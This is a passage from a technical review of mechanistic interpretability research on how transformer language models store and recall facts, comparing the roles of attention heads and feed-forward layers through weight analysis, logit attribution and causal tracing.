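Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that the mathematics does not require reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup, although calling a neuron's two vectors a key and a value suggests one. The product of a vector and a matrix is the same whether one treats each column as a pattern to detect in the input or each row as stored content that the input retrieves. Beckmann suggests distinguishing recall from detection by how concentrated the weights behind an output are, since recall should depend mostly on one input feature and detection on many. No one has yet applied this test to a trained model, and doing so would first require a reliable way to separate the model's features, which polysemantic neurons make difficult.

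Nor is the form of a memory peculiar to feed-forward layers. Irie and colleagues revisit a result from the 1960s about layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix W. Plain gradient descent changes such a matrix, at each training input xₜ, by the product of that input and an error signal eₜ. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is therefore

xW = xW₀ + Σₜ (x · xₜ) eₜ

where W₀ is the matrix before training. The sum has the form of attention without a softmax, with every training input as a key and the matching error signal as its value. Any matrix trained this way is in that sense a memory of its training data, and the matrices W_V and W_O inside an attention head are no exception. The studies by Geva and colleagues found patterns and related words in feed-forward weights, but they did not look for associations in the attention weights of the same models.

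## Evidence from attention weights: heads that copy from the prompt and heads that hold associations

Researchers can search the attention weights for associations too. According to *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* (RowanWang, 2022), the least controversial common view of Transformers is that attention moves information between tokens. But a head could also store information and add it to what it moves.

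### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues describe each head by two matrices. The query-key matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head looks, because the score that position i gives to position j, before scaling, is

xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

The value-output matrix, W_V W_O, determines what a token contributes to the head's output when the head attends to it. If two positions attend equally strongly to "France", that token contributes the same vector at both.

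In the first layer, xⱼ is simply the embedding of a word, leaving aside position and normalisation. With E for the embedding table and U for the unembedding, one can therefore multiply out the whole path from input word to output word:

E W_V W_O U

This matrix has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" is how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it puts all its attention on "France". If the entry is 5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the head adds 4. The prompt determines how much each row counts, but training has already fixed the rows. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion entries. Training can't set them independently, because a typical small head passes every word through a vector of only 64 numbers.

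A head copies if each word's row mainly raises the score of that same word. If the row for "France" raises the score of "Paris" instead, the head holds an association, and its weights store the fact as much as a feed-forward neuron's key and value could.

### Models without feed-forward layers

To see what heads learn by themselves, Elhage and colleagues trained small models that had attention but no feed-forward layers. With one layer, the embedding and unembedding tables still link pairs of neighbouring words, and each head adds patterns of the form "A … B, then C", which they call skip-trigrams. The query-key matrix links the current word B to an earlier word A, and the value-output matrix links A to the next word C. Some real examples:

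| Earlier word | Current word | Next word the head promotes | What the pattern reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | an idiom |
| Ralph | R | alph | a name that the tokenizer sometimes splits |
| Israel | K | nes | the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

The last pattern is parametric knowledge, because the name of the parliament is not in the prompt and this model has no feed-forward layers that could supply it. Attention weights, together with the embedding tables, can therefore store facts. This does not show that they do so in a full GPT, where the feed-forward layers could store the same facts.

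Even in the one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues classified 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, based on the eigenvalues of each head's matrix. A matrix that maps words to themselves has mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random one has about as many negative as positive. Elhage and colleagues caution that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some of the words the head attends to.

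Splitting a pattern between two matrices also causes errors. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output depends only on "keep". The same problem occurs with factual prompts. "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" end in the same word, so in a one-layer model a head that attends to "France" promotes the same words in both. A second head could help by attending to "capital" and promoting capitals in general. Suppose the first head adds 3 to the scores of "Paris" and "euro", and the second adds 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "London". "Paris" then has the highest score, with 5 against 3 for "euro" and 2 for "London", even though neither head has combined the subject with the relation.

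### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed used this mainly to repeat sequences that had already occurred in the text. They call the second-layer heads that do this induction heads.

If each word and the full stop is one token, the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" has five tokens. A first-layer head attends one position back and copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs" as well as its own embedding. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Mrs" and computes its keys mainly from the copied information. The key at "Dursley" therefore represents "comes after Mrs" and matches the query. If this score is 5 and the scores at the other four positions are 0, "Dursley"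 gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the attention. The head's value-output matrix then copies "Dursley", raising its logit.

A single attention layer can't look up which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, because its scores depend on the two tokens it compares and not on what came before the earlier one. Induction heads in a two-layer model can do this for any pair of tokens. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens three times in a row, the induction heads still attended to the correct tokens.

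So no weight has to link "Mrs" to "Dursley". The weights do store something more general, which Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, make explicit. They write the matrices of an induction head as associative memories, meaning sums of the form

W = Σᵢ uᵢᵀ vᵢ

If the vectors uᵢ have length one and are nearly perpendicular to each other, multiplying uᵢ by W gives approximately vᵢ. In the construction, one matrix pairs each word with the trace that the same word leaves one position later, and another pairs each word with its own unembedding direction. The head stores many associations, but each links a word to itself.

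### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In the models they followed through training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after the first 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A 0.4 reduction in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5 on average. Induction heads appeared over the same period, except in one-layer models, which never formed them and never learned much from context.

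Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes induction possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the models without feed-forward layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads.

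The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters but did not remove heads from the full-scale ones, and they rate that evidence as correlational. Heads might also cooperate in other ways that develop at the same time and account for some of the in-context learning. Hritik Bansal and colleagues later examined a model with 66 billion parameters and, as Wang and Sato report, found that many induction heads were also among the heads most important for in-context learning. This suggests that induction heads play a large role, but does not show that they account for most of it. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* still describes the timing as an "interesting coincidence" and says that little is known about why models have several such heads.

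Some induction heads do more than repeat earlier text. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. It scored 0.20 on their test of literal copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text word for word. Translation requires knowledge that isn't stated in the prompt, so some weights must link the French word to the English one. The head's own value-output matrix might hold that link, or earlier layers might already have given the two words similar vectors, in which case the head still only copies.

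### Prompts that contradict a stored fact

To separate copying from recall, researchers give a model a false statement and then ask about the same fact. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, gave the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the true capital 43%.

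Yu and colleagues projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and compared the scores of the prompt's city and the true capital. One head in layer 15 consistently gave the true capital the higher score. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, the model answered with the prompt's city 86% of the time and the true capital only 4%. This large effect overstates how much the model depends on the head, because a negative factor makes the head lower the score of the answer it normally raises, whereas multiplying by zero would only have removed its contribution. Strengthening the head raised true answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough because feed-forward layers hold the facts.

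The head's value-output matrix writes most strongly to certain directions, and many of these promote words related to geography when projected onto the vocabulary. The same adjustments did not have the same effect on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, so the head doesn't seem to represent stored knowledge in general.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed groups of heads instead. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without the false statement, so its weights must have held the fact. They use "memory heads" for heads that favour the stored answer and "context heads" for heads that favour the prompt's answer. They found these heads by replacing the false city with a placeholder, copying one head's resulting activation into a normal run while holding the other heads fixed, and measuring how the answer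 changed.

On questions about capitals, averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads selected on capitals also affected answers to questions about official languages, countries and continents, which is why Jin and colleagues call them universal. But all these questions concern geography, so the result is compatible with the narrower role that Yu and colleagues found.

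A head can also favour a stored fact without holding or retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) traced the competition between a stored fact and a false word in the prompt to a few heads in the last layers of the smallest GPT-2. Two of these heads strongly favoured the true answer, and both attended mainly to the false word and lowered its logit. This can leave the true answer with the higher logit if other parts of the model have already promoted it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the possibility that one of these heads suppresses copying in general. If so, the head would also lower the logit of a correct answer stated in the prompt, and calling it a factual head would be misleading.

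### How stable the roles are

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The false word also got a markedly lower logit when the prompt did not repeat the false statement word for word. Induction heads respond to exact repetition, so the original prompts probably made copying look stronger than it would be in ordinary text.

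Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a paragraph of coherent support for the same falsehood. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer in the one-sentence case, then tested those heads on the paragraphs.

| Head removed (layer, head) | Change in probability of the prompt's answer, one sentence | Same, whole paragraph |
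|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four reversed their effect. Combining interventions didn't reliably help either. The true answer had a probability of 0.03 with the paragraphs. Intervening on the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but on the best ten to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in early heads altering the inputs to later ones. The term "memory head" may therefore better describe what a head does on one kind of prompt than what its weights contain.

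Yu and colleagues (2023) found that models give the stored answer more often when they are larger and when the question is about a country that occurs often in the training data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural part of that study on 31 models. The effect of size held overall. The effect of frequency was clear in 17 models and absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

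The wording of the prompt mattered more than either finding suggests. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%, though in several other model families unrelated text lowered that share. A head that Yu and colleagues identified with one template may well matter less, or differently, with another.

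Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without a false statement in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors in the test. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no stored fact for copying to override, so the example gives no evidence about a conflict between heads.

### When earlier layers have already changed the input

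*The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two hypotheses, one that feed-forward layers hold a model's knowledge and the other that attention matters more for storing it. To support the second, it cites Yu and colleagues' 2023 experiments on capitals, among others. Those experiments measured a head's direct contribution and the effect of rescaling it. Neither measurement shows that the head stores facts, and Yu and colleagues place the stored facts in the feed-forward layers.

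The difficulty is that a head in layer 15 receives the residual stream above "Poland", not the word's bare embedding. Leaving normalisation aside, one can split what the head takes from position j accordingly:

xⱼ W_V W_O = eⱼ W_V W_O + Σ aₗ W_V W_O + Σ mₗ W_V W_O

Here eⱼ is the embedding at position j, and the two sums are what earlier attention and feed-forward layers added there. If the first term already promotes "Warsaw", the head's own weights hold at least part of the link between Poland and Warsaw. If the promotion comes mainly from the last sum, feed-forward layers have contributed, but how much is unclear. They may have added Warsaw itself, which the head only copied, or a fuller description of Poland, which the head's matrix then converted into Warsaw.

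Jin and colleagues found that blocking early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL greatly changed the probability of the answer, while blocking late ones had little or no effect. They suggest that early feed-forward layers add information to the model's representation of the subject, and that late attention heads extract the attribute from it.

Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested two heads that move country names to the last position. They applied each head's value-output matrix to a country's embedding, without any enrichment. The layer 9 head's matrix still produced some capital cities, but the layer 10 head's did not. Lv and colleagues describe the layer 10 head as an amplifier for whichever answer is already strongest in the residual stream.

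The layer 9 head thus seems to store knowledge, though perhaps other parts of the model do too. Countries and their capitals occur in similar texts, so training may already have given related embeddings to "France" and "Paris", and to "Poland" and "Warsaw". A head could then turn countries into capitals by one general adjustment, and the embedding tables would hold much of the information about which capital belongs to which country.

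## Evidence from recorded predictions: what each sublayer adds to the next word

A head's matrix may be able to turn "France" into "Paris", but reading the matrix does not show whether the head does so on a particular prompt. To check, researchers run the model, record the vector that each sublayer adds at the last position, and calculate that vector's direct contribution to the answer's score. They can then compare attention and feed-forward layers on the same scale, which they cannot do by reading the weights of each separately.

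### The logit lens

Because layers only add to the residual stream, one can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding after any layer, as if it were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, dates from 2020 and gives next-word probabilities at every depth.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, recorded the top next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompt gives the capital of Somalia as an example and then asks for the capital of Poland. In the early layers, the top word was unrelated to the question. It was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. They tested six models, ranging from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and in most of them the country also appeared before its capital.

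The logit lens shows the depth at which an answer becomes visible, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for models like BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper suggests that the reason is representational drift, in which middle layers may represent the same information along different directions from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small linear adjustment for each layer and applying it before the unembedding.

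### Dividing the score among sublayers

Direct logit attribution projects a single sublayer's output onto the vocabulary, instead of the running total. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens identifies where an answer becomes visible, while direct logit attribution identifies which component writes it.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) measures how much each term of the residual sum adds to the gap between the answer's logit and a rival word's, because a contribution matters only in comparison with other words. It also splits each attention term among the positions it came from, then splits each position's share among the words already mixed into it. In the paper's illustration, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". An earlier word, "upon", makes up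 half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. This method traces the score back to words in the prompt, but not to the weights that mixed them.

The final normalisation makes the sizes of contributions harder to compare, because its divisor depends on the whole stream. If a head adds a vector that would contribute 6 logits without normalisation and the divisor is 2, its measured contribution is 3 logits. If later layers enlarge the stream until the divisor is 6, the measured contribution of the same vector falls to 1 logit. The divisor also varies between prompts, so a head may appear to contribute different amounts on two prompts even if it added the same vector both times.

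### From scores to probabilities

The softmax causes a further difficulty. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) illustrates it with a vocabulary of four words. The stream gives the words scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a sublayer or neuron then adds a number to each score.

| Scores added | Scores after | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% |
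| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 20%, 7%, 20%, 53% |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 20%, 7%, 20%, 53% |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 64%, 3%, 9%, 24% |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −5, 0, 1, 2 | 0%, 9%, 24%, 66% |

Adding 6 to the first word's score instead of 3 makes no difference to the probabilities if every other word's score also rises by 3 more. A positive raw score therefore doesn't guarantee that a sublayer makes a word more likely. In the fourth row, the fourth word gains 2 points but drops from 64% to 24% because the first word gains more.

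The order of addition also matters. Suppose the vector (6, 2, 2, 2) is the sum of two sublayers' outputs, each (3, 1, 1, 1). The lower sublayer raises the first word's probability from 3% to 20%, and the upper one raises it from 20% to 64%. Measured by the rise in probability, the upper sublayer contributes more than twice as much, even though both add the same vector.

Yu and Ananiadou prefer the increase in log probability:

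score(v) = log P(w | h + v) − log P(w | h)

where h is the stream just before the sublayer adds v, and both probabilities come from applying the unembedding directly. In the example, the lower sublayer scores 1.81 and the upper one 1.19. That is closer to equal, though now the lower one gets more credit. If one scores whole sublayers in the order in which they run, the scores add up exactly to the total rise in log probability between the embedding and the last layer. (Scores for single neurons add up only approximately, since each neuron in a layer is compared with the same starting stream.)

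Scoring neurons by probability or by log probability affects which layers seem to hold knowledge. In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou moved from the first vector to the last in 60 equal steps. The log probability of the answer rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, while the probability rose that way only over the last 20. When they picked important neurons by the rise in probability, they found them in layers 23 to 31, but when they used log probability, they found them from layer 17 upward.

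They then tested each score by setting the ten feed-forward neurons it ranked highest to zero. The average probability of the right answer fell most when neurons were chosen by log-probability increase, from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Choosing neurons by a score close to direct logit attribution lowered it almost as much, to 3.6% and 10.8%. Removing the most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely in both models.

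### Six kinds of answer in two models

Yu and Ananiadou used this score to compare attention and feed-forward layers on TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept a sentence only if the model ranked the right word among its top ten predictions and above every other word of its kind, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large (36 layers) and 3,141 for Llama-7B (32 layers).

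For this purpose they also divided attention heads into neurons. A head in Llama-7B has 128 internal dimensions, and each one pairs a column of W_V with a row of W_O. An attention neuron therefore has a fixed input vector and a fixed output vector, like a feed-forward neuron. However, it has no cut-off at zero, and the attention weight scales what it adds. The table gives the sum of all neuron scores in each kind of sublayer.

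| Kind of answer | Attention, GPT-2 large | Feed-forward, GPT-2 large | Attention, Llama-7B | Feed-forward, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Capital | 6.7 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Country | 6.6 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Number | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Month | 4.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Attention contributes clearly more than feed-forward layers for languages, countries and months in both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, while feed-forward layers contribute more for numbers. For capitals, the two contributions are nearly equal in Llama-7B but not in GPT-2 large. For colours, the larger contributor differs between the models. On this evidence, neither sublayer is the general source of answers, and the balance depends on both the kind of fact and the model.

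These totals are small differences between large positive and negative amounts. For languages in Llama-7B, the positive scores of feed-forward neurons add up to 77.4, so the negative scores must add up to about −75 to give the total of 2.5. The positive scores of attention neurons add up to only 30.5. If we added only the scores of neurons that favour the answer, feed-forward layers would appear to contribute more than attention layers for every kind of answer in both models.

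The result for depth is more uniform. The ten highest-scoring sublayers for each kind of answer all lie between layers 19 and 33 in GPT-2 large and between layers 16 and 31 in Llama-7B, counting from 0. Related kinds of answer share sublayers. The attention sublayer in layer 26 of GPT-2 large, and in layer 23 of Llama-7B, ranks first for languages, capitals and countries. They also share individual heads. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer, the probability of answers of that kind fell by about half, while the probability of unrelated kinds fell by less than 10%.

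Some of the apparent depth may come from the measurement, which has the same weakness as the logit lens. If a lower layer adds information that the unembedding can't yet read, the measurement attributes that information to the later layer that makes it readable.

Yu and Ananiadou also zeroed the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons for each sentence. This lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank) by 96.3% in GPT-2 large and 96.9% in Llama-7B. Zeroing 300 random neurons lowered it by less than 1%.

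Yu and Ananiadou chose the 300 neurons separately for each sentence, taking those that most raised the probability of its answer. Across all neurons, the total increases and decreases are both so large that removing a few of the strongest positive neurons can erase the net increase. For capitals in Llama-7B, the 300 neurons have a combined score of 10.7, and all neurons together have a net score of 10.6. Removing the 300 should therefore cancel about the entire rise in log probability, whatever the remaining neurons hold, so the result doesn't show that the fact is held in just 300 of the model's roughly 483,000 neurons.

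### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons with high scores value neurons, since these neurons directly raise the answer's probability. They also looked for query neurons, which help activate value neurons, by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output with a value neuron's input vector.

Suppose an early feed-forward neuron at the word "France" adds a vector that has no direct effect on the logit of "Paris". That vector has a dot product of 4 with the input vector of an attention neuron in layer 23. The attention neuron's head gives "France" an attention weight of 0.8, and each unit of the neuron's activation raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.5. Ignoring normalisation, the early neuron indirectly raises the logit of "Paris" by 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, but direct logit attribution attributes all of this increase to layer 23.

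In both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, the sublayers that contributed most to activating attention value neurons were mainly feed-forward layers in the lower and middle parts of the network. Attention layers somewhat above the middle contributed heavily to activating feed-forward value neurons. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallow feed-forward layers, mean reciprocal rank fell by 92% in GPT-2 large and 87% in Llama-7B, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by only about 1%.

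Most value neurons promote words related to the answer, such as one in layer 29 of GPT-2 large that favours Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and other countries. Few query neurons promote a recognisable group of words, so vocabulary projection would have missed most of them. One in the bottom layer of the same model favours "Lion", "Bull" and "Gladiator".

Query neurons also vary more from sentence to sentence than value neurons. In Llama-7B, most sentences with the same kind of answer shared about 14% of the top 300 value neurons, but only 5% of the query neurons. In GPT-2 large, the figures were 28% and 16%. This fits the idea that the early feed-forward layers hold individual facts, since different facts should involve different weights. It fits equally well with early neurons that only recognise the subject. If the model lost the information that "France" is a country, it would fail to produce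 the capital even if the link to Paris were intact elsewhere.

### Facts as sums of partial answers

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, direct logit attribution often shows that one layer supplies most of the boost to the correct word in factual recall. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less clear-cut pattern in *Summing Up the Facts*. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and split each head's contribution into the parts that came from the subject and from the words that express the relation.

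Chughtai and colleagues call an attention head a subject head if the subject's share of its contribution is more than ten times the relation's. On the Colosseum prompt, the update from the subject favours words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Subject heads promote words associated with the subject whatever the question is. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries without favouring the right one. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation, and promote words associated with each. The model predicts "Italy" because all the contributions promote it, though many of them would not rank it first on their own.

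Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6. It could also add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then answer "yes" only if the total exceeds 1.5, so neither test is enough on its own.

The feed-forward layers behaved like relation heads. At the last position they promoted many countries, sports or cities, depending on the relation, but promoted the correct one no more than the others. Their output hardly changed with the subject. Yu (2023) had found a similar division in an earlier account of the log-probability method, using a 16-layer model and the prompt "The capital of France is". Attention in layers 12 to 15 contributed most to distinguishing "Paris" from "London", the capital of a different country. Feed-forward layers 11 to 13 contributed most to distinguishing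 "Paris" from "Bordeaux", a French city that isn't a capital. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result closely matches the one from Pythia, with attention contributing information specific to France and the feed-forward layers contributing information specific to capitals.

This also makes the table of totals harder to interpret. A feed-forward layer that raises the scores of all countries equally makes "Italy" more probable relative to words that aren't countries, so the layer is credited with an increase in log-probability. But it gets no credit when "Italy" is compared with "Spain", because the difference between their scores stays the same. Whether the layer supplies the fact depends on whether "the answer is a country" counts as part of the fact.

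In Yu's case study, the useful attention contributions all came from the position of "France". With the attention weights held fixed, the word's plain embedding mattered more to these contributions than anything the earlier layers had added at that position. This agrees with the result of applying one GPT-2 head's value-output matrix to plain country embeddings, and it suggests that some heads store part of the association. Chughtai and colleagues instead accept Jin and colleagues' suggestion that early feed-forward layers first enrich the subject's vector. But their dataset was small and handwritten, and they did not measure this enrichment because they examined feed-forward layers only at the last position.

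### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo and colleagues make the strongest case that recall at the last position happens in the feed-forward layers. In their GPT-2 medium example, "Poland" is still the top prediction after attention in layer 19. The feed-forward layer then adds a vector, and "Warsaw" replaces "Poland".

They saved o and inserted it into a prompt unrelated to capitals, a repeated list of the words "table mug free China" that stops just before "China". The model normally continues with "China", but when o replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across 248 countries and territories, this substitution moved the capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, possibly because the model did not know those capitals well. The method was weaker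 for capitals in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

So one feed-forward output can act as a general "capital of" operation. But for that very reason it can't contain the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. With U_w for the unembedding column of word w, and leaving normalisation and later layers aside, the gap between the two cities after the addition is

(h + o) · (U_Beijing − U_Warsaw) = h · (U_Beijing − U_Warsaw) + o · (U_Beijing − U_Warsaw)

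The last term is the same for both countries, because o is the same. If "Beijing" ranks first for China and "Warsaw" ranks first for Poland, the difference must come from h, the stream before the feed-forward layer. The stream for China must already favor Beijing more than the stream for Poland does, even though both cities still rank below the country's own name. The vector o raises capitals over countries, and Chughtai and colleagues found feed-forward layers in Pythia doing the same. The pairing of country and capital must lie in earlier layers or in the embedding and unembedding tables.

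Merullo and colleagues also removed feed-forward layers from the top down, a sixth of them at a time, and compared prompts that contain the answer with prompts that don't. Removing 24 feed-forward layers from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM lowered accuracy by 17 points when the model only had to repeat a colour word from the prompt, and by 73 points, to 1%, when it had to produce the capitalised form. They found the same contrast with capital cities. The upper feed-forward layers are therefore much less necessary for copying than for recall, but capitalising a word requires no fact about the world, so these layers may be needed for transforming words in general.

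### Depth profiles in newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2019 to 2023. More recent measurements cover larger models, but mostly on text that doesn't test facts. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B and found that its top five words began to match the model's final top five at about the depth where sublayer outputs shrink relative to the stream, after the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current position. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) likewise found that in 14 models, preference for an answer to multiple-choice questions becomes strongest only after the middle layers.

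Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that the prediction itself forms so late. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models where they compared the methods, the ordinary logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last part of the network. The tuned lens already ranked the model's eventual choice first at about 20% of positions after the first layer.

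They divide the network into three phases. In the first, which takes up about 20% of the layers on average, attention and feed-forward layers introduce candidate words, and the share of positions where the model's final choice is already the top candidate rises from 20% to 35%. The middle phase, about 59% of the layers, narrows down the candidates. The last, about 21%, puts the chosen word into a form that the unembedding can decode. In deeper models, the middle phase is longer, while the first and last phases grow little.

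Lombardo and colleagues also compared the size of feed-forward outputs with that of attention outputs, and found that the balance in the first phase differed between the Qwen and OLMo families. So which sublayer introduces the candidates depends on the model, even among models of similar size and date. The early figures may also overstate what the first layers contribute. A lens trained on 226 million tokens can itself learn that "the" often follows "of", and such patterns could account for much of a 20% success rate on ordinary text.

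### Written late, stored elsewhere

If the last phase mainly converts a prediction into readable form, the layers with the largest direct contributions may hold little of the knowledge behind it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, shows an influence that direct logit attribution misses. On determinant problems in a Gemma model, the strongest attention head directly contributed 0.00 logits to the wrong sign's lead, and the strongest feed-forward layer contributed 2.89. But on another set of problems, removing late heads that also had no direct contribution changed the lead, because those heads acted through the feed-forward layers above them.

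An early feed-forward layer can also affect the next word through later attention heads. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removed components instead of recording their outputs, and found that feed-forward layers contributed more to factual words than attention did. Yu and Ananiadou's net scores, however, are higher for attention on languages and countries. Both results can be right, because a later head's recorded score includes whatever it produced from early feed-forward output.

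## Evidence from restoring and blocking activations

A sublayer's direct contribution measures how much it added to the answer's score in one run, but the model might have given the same answer without it. To find out whether an answer depends on a sublayer, researchers change activations while the model runs and see how the prediction changes. They can damage the input and restore one activation from the undamaged run, which tests whether that activation carries enough information to recover the answer. They can also leave the input alone and block one activation to test whether the model needs it. The two kinds of test disagree in some newer models.

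### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that restores activations. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", about three times as large as the normal variation among embeddings. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run has the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researchers swap in the clean vector they saved. The model computes everything after that point as usual. They then compare the probability P of "Seattle" in the three runs:

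total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% after restoring one vector. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of the restored vector is 25 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. This effect at the subject's last token was the new finding. Restoring the residual stream at the last position of the prompt in the top layers also helped, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

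To compare sublayers, they restored only the attention outputs or only the feed-forward outputs. They did this across a window of neighbouring layers because a single sublayer adds too little to make much difference, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt.

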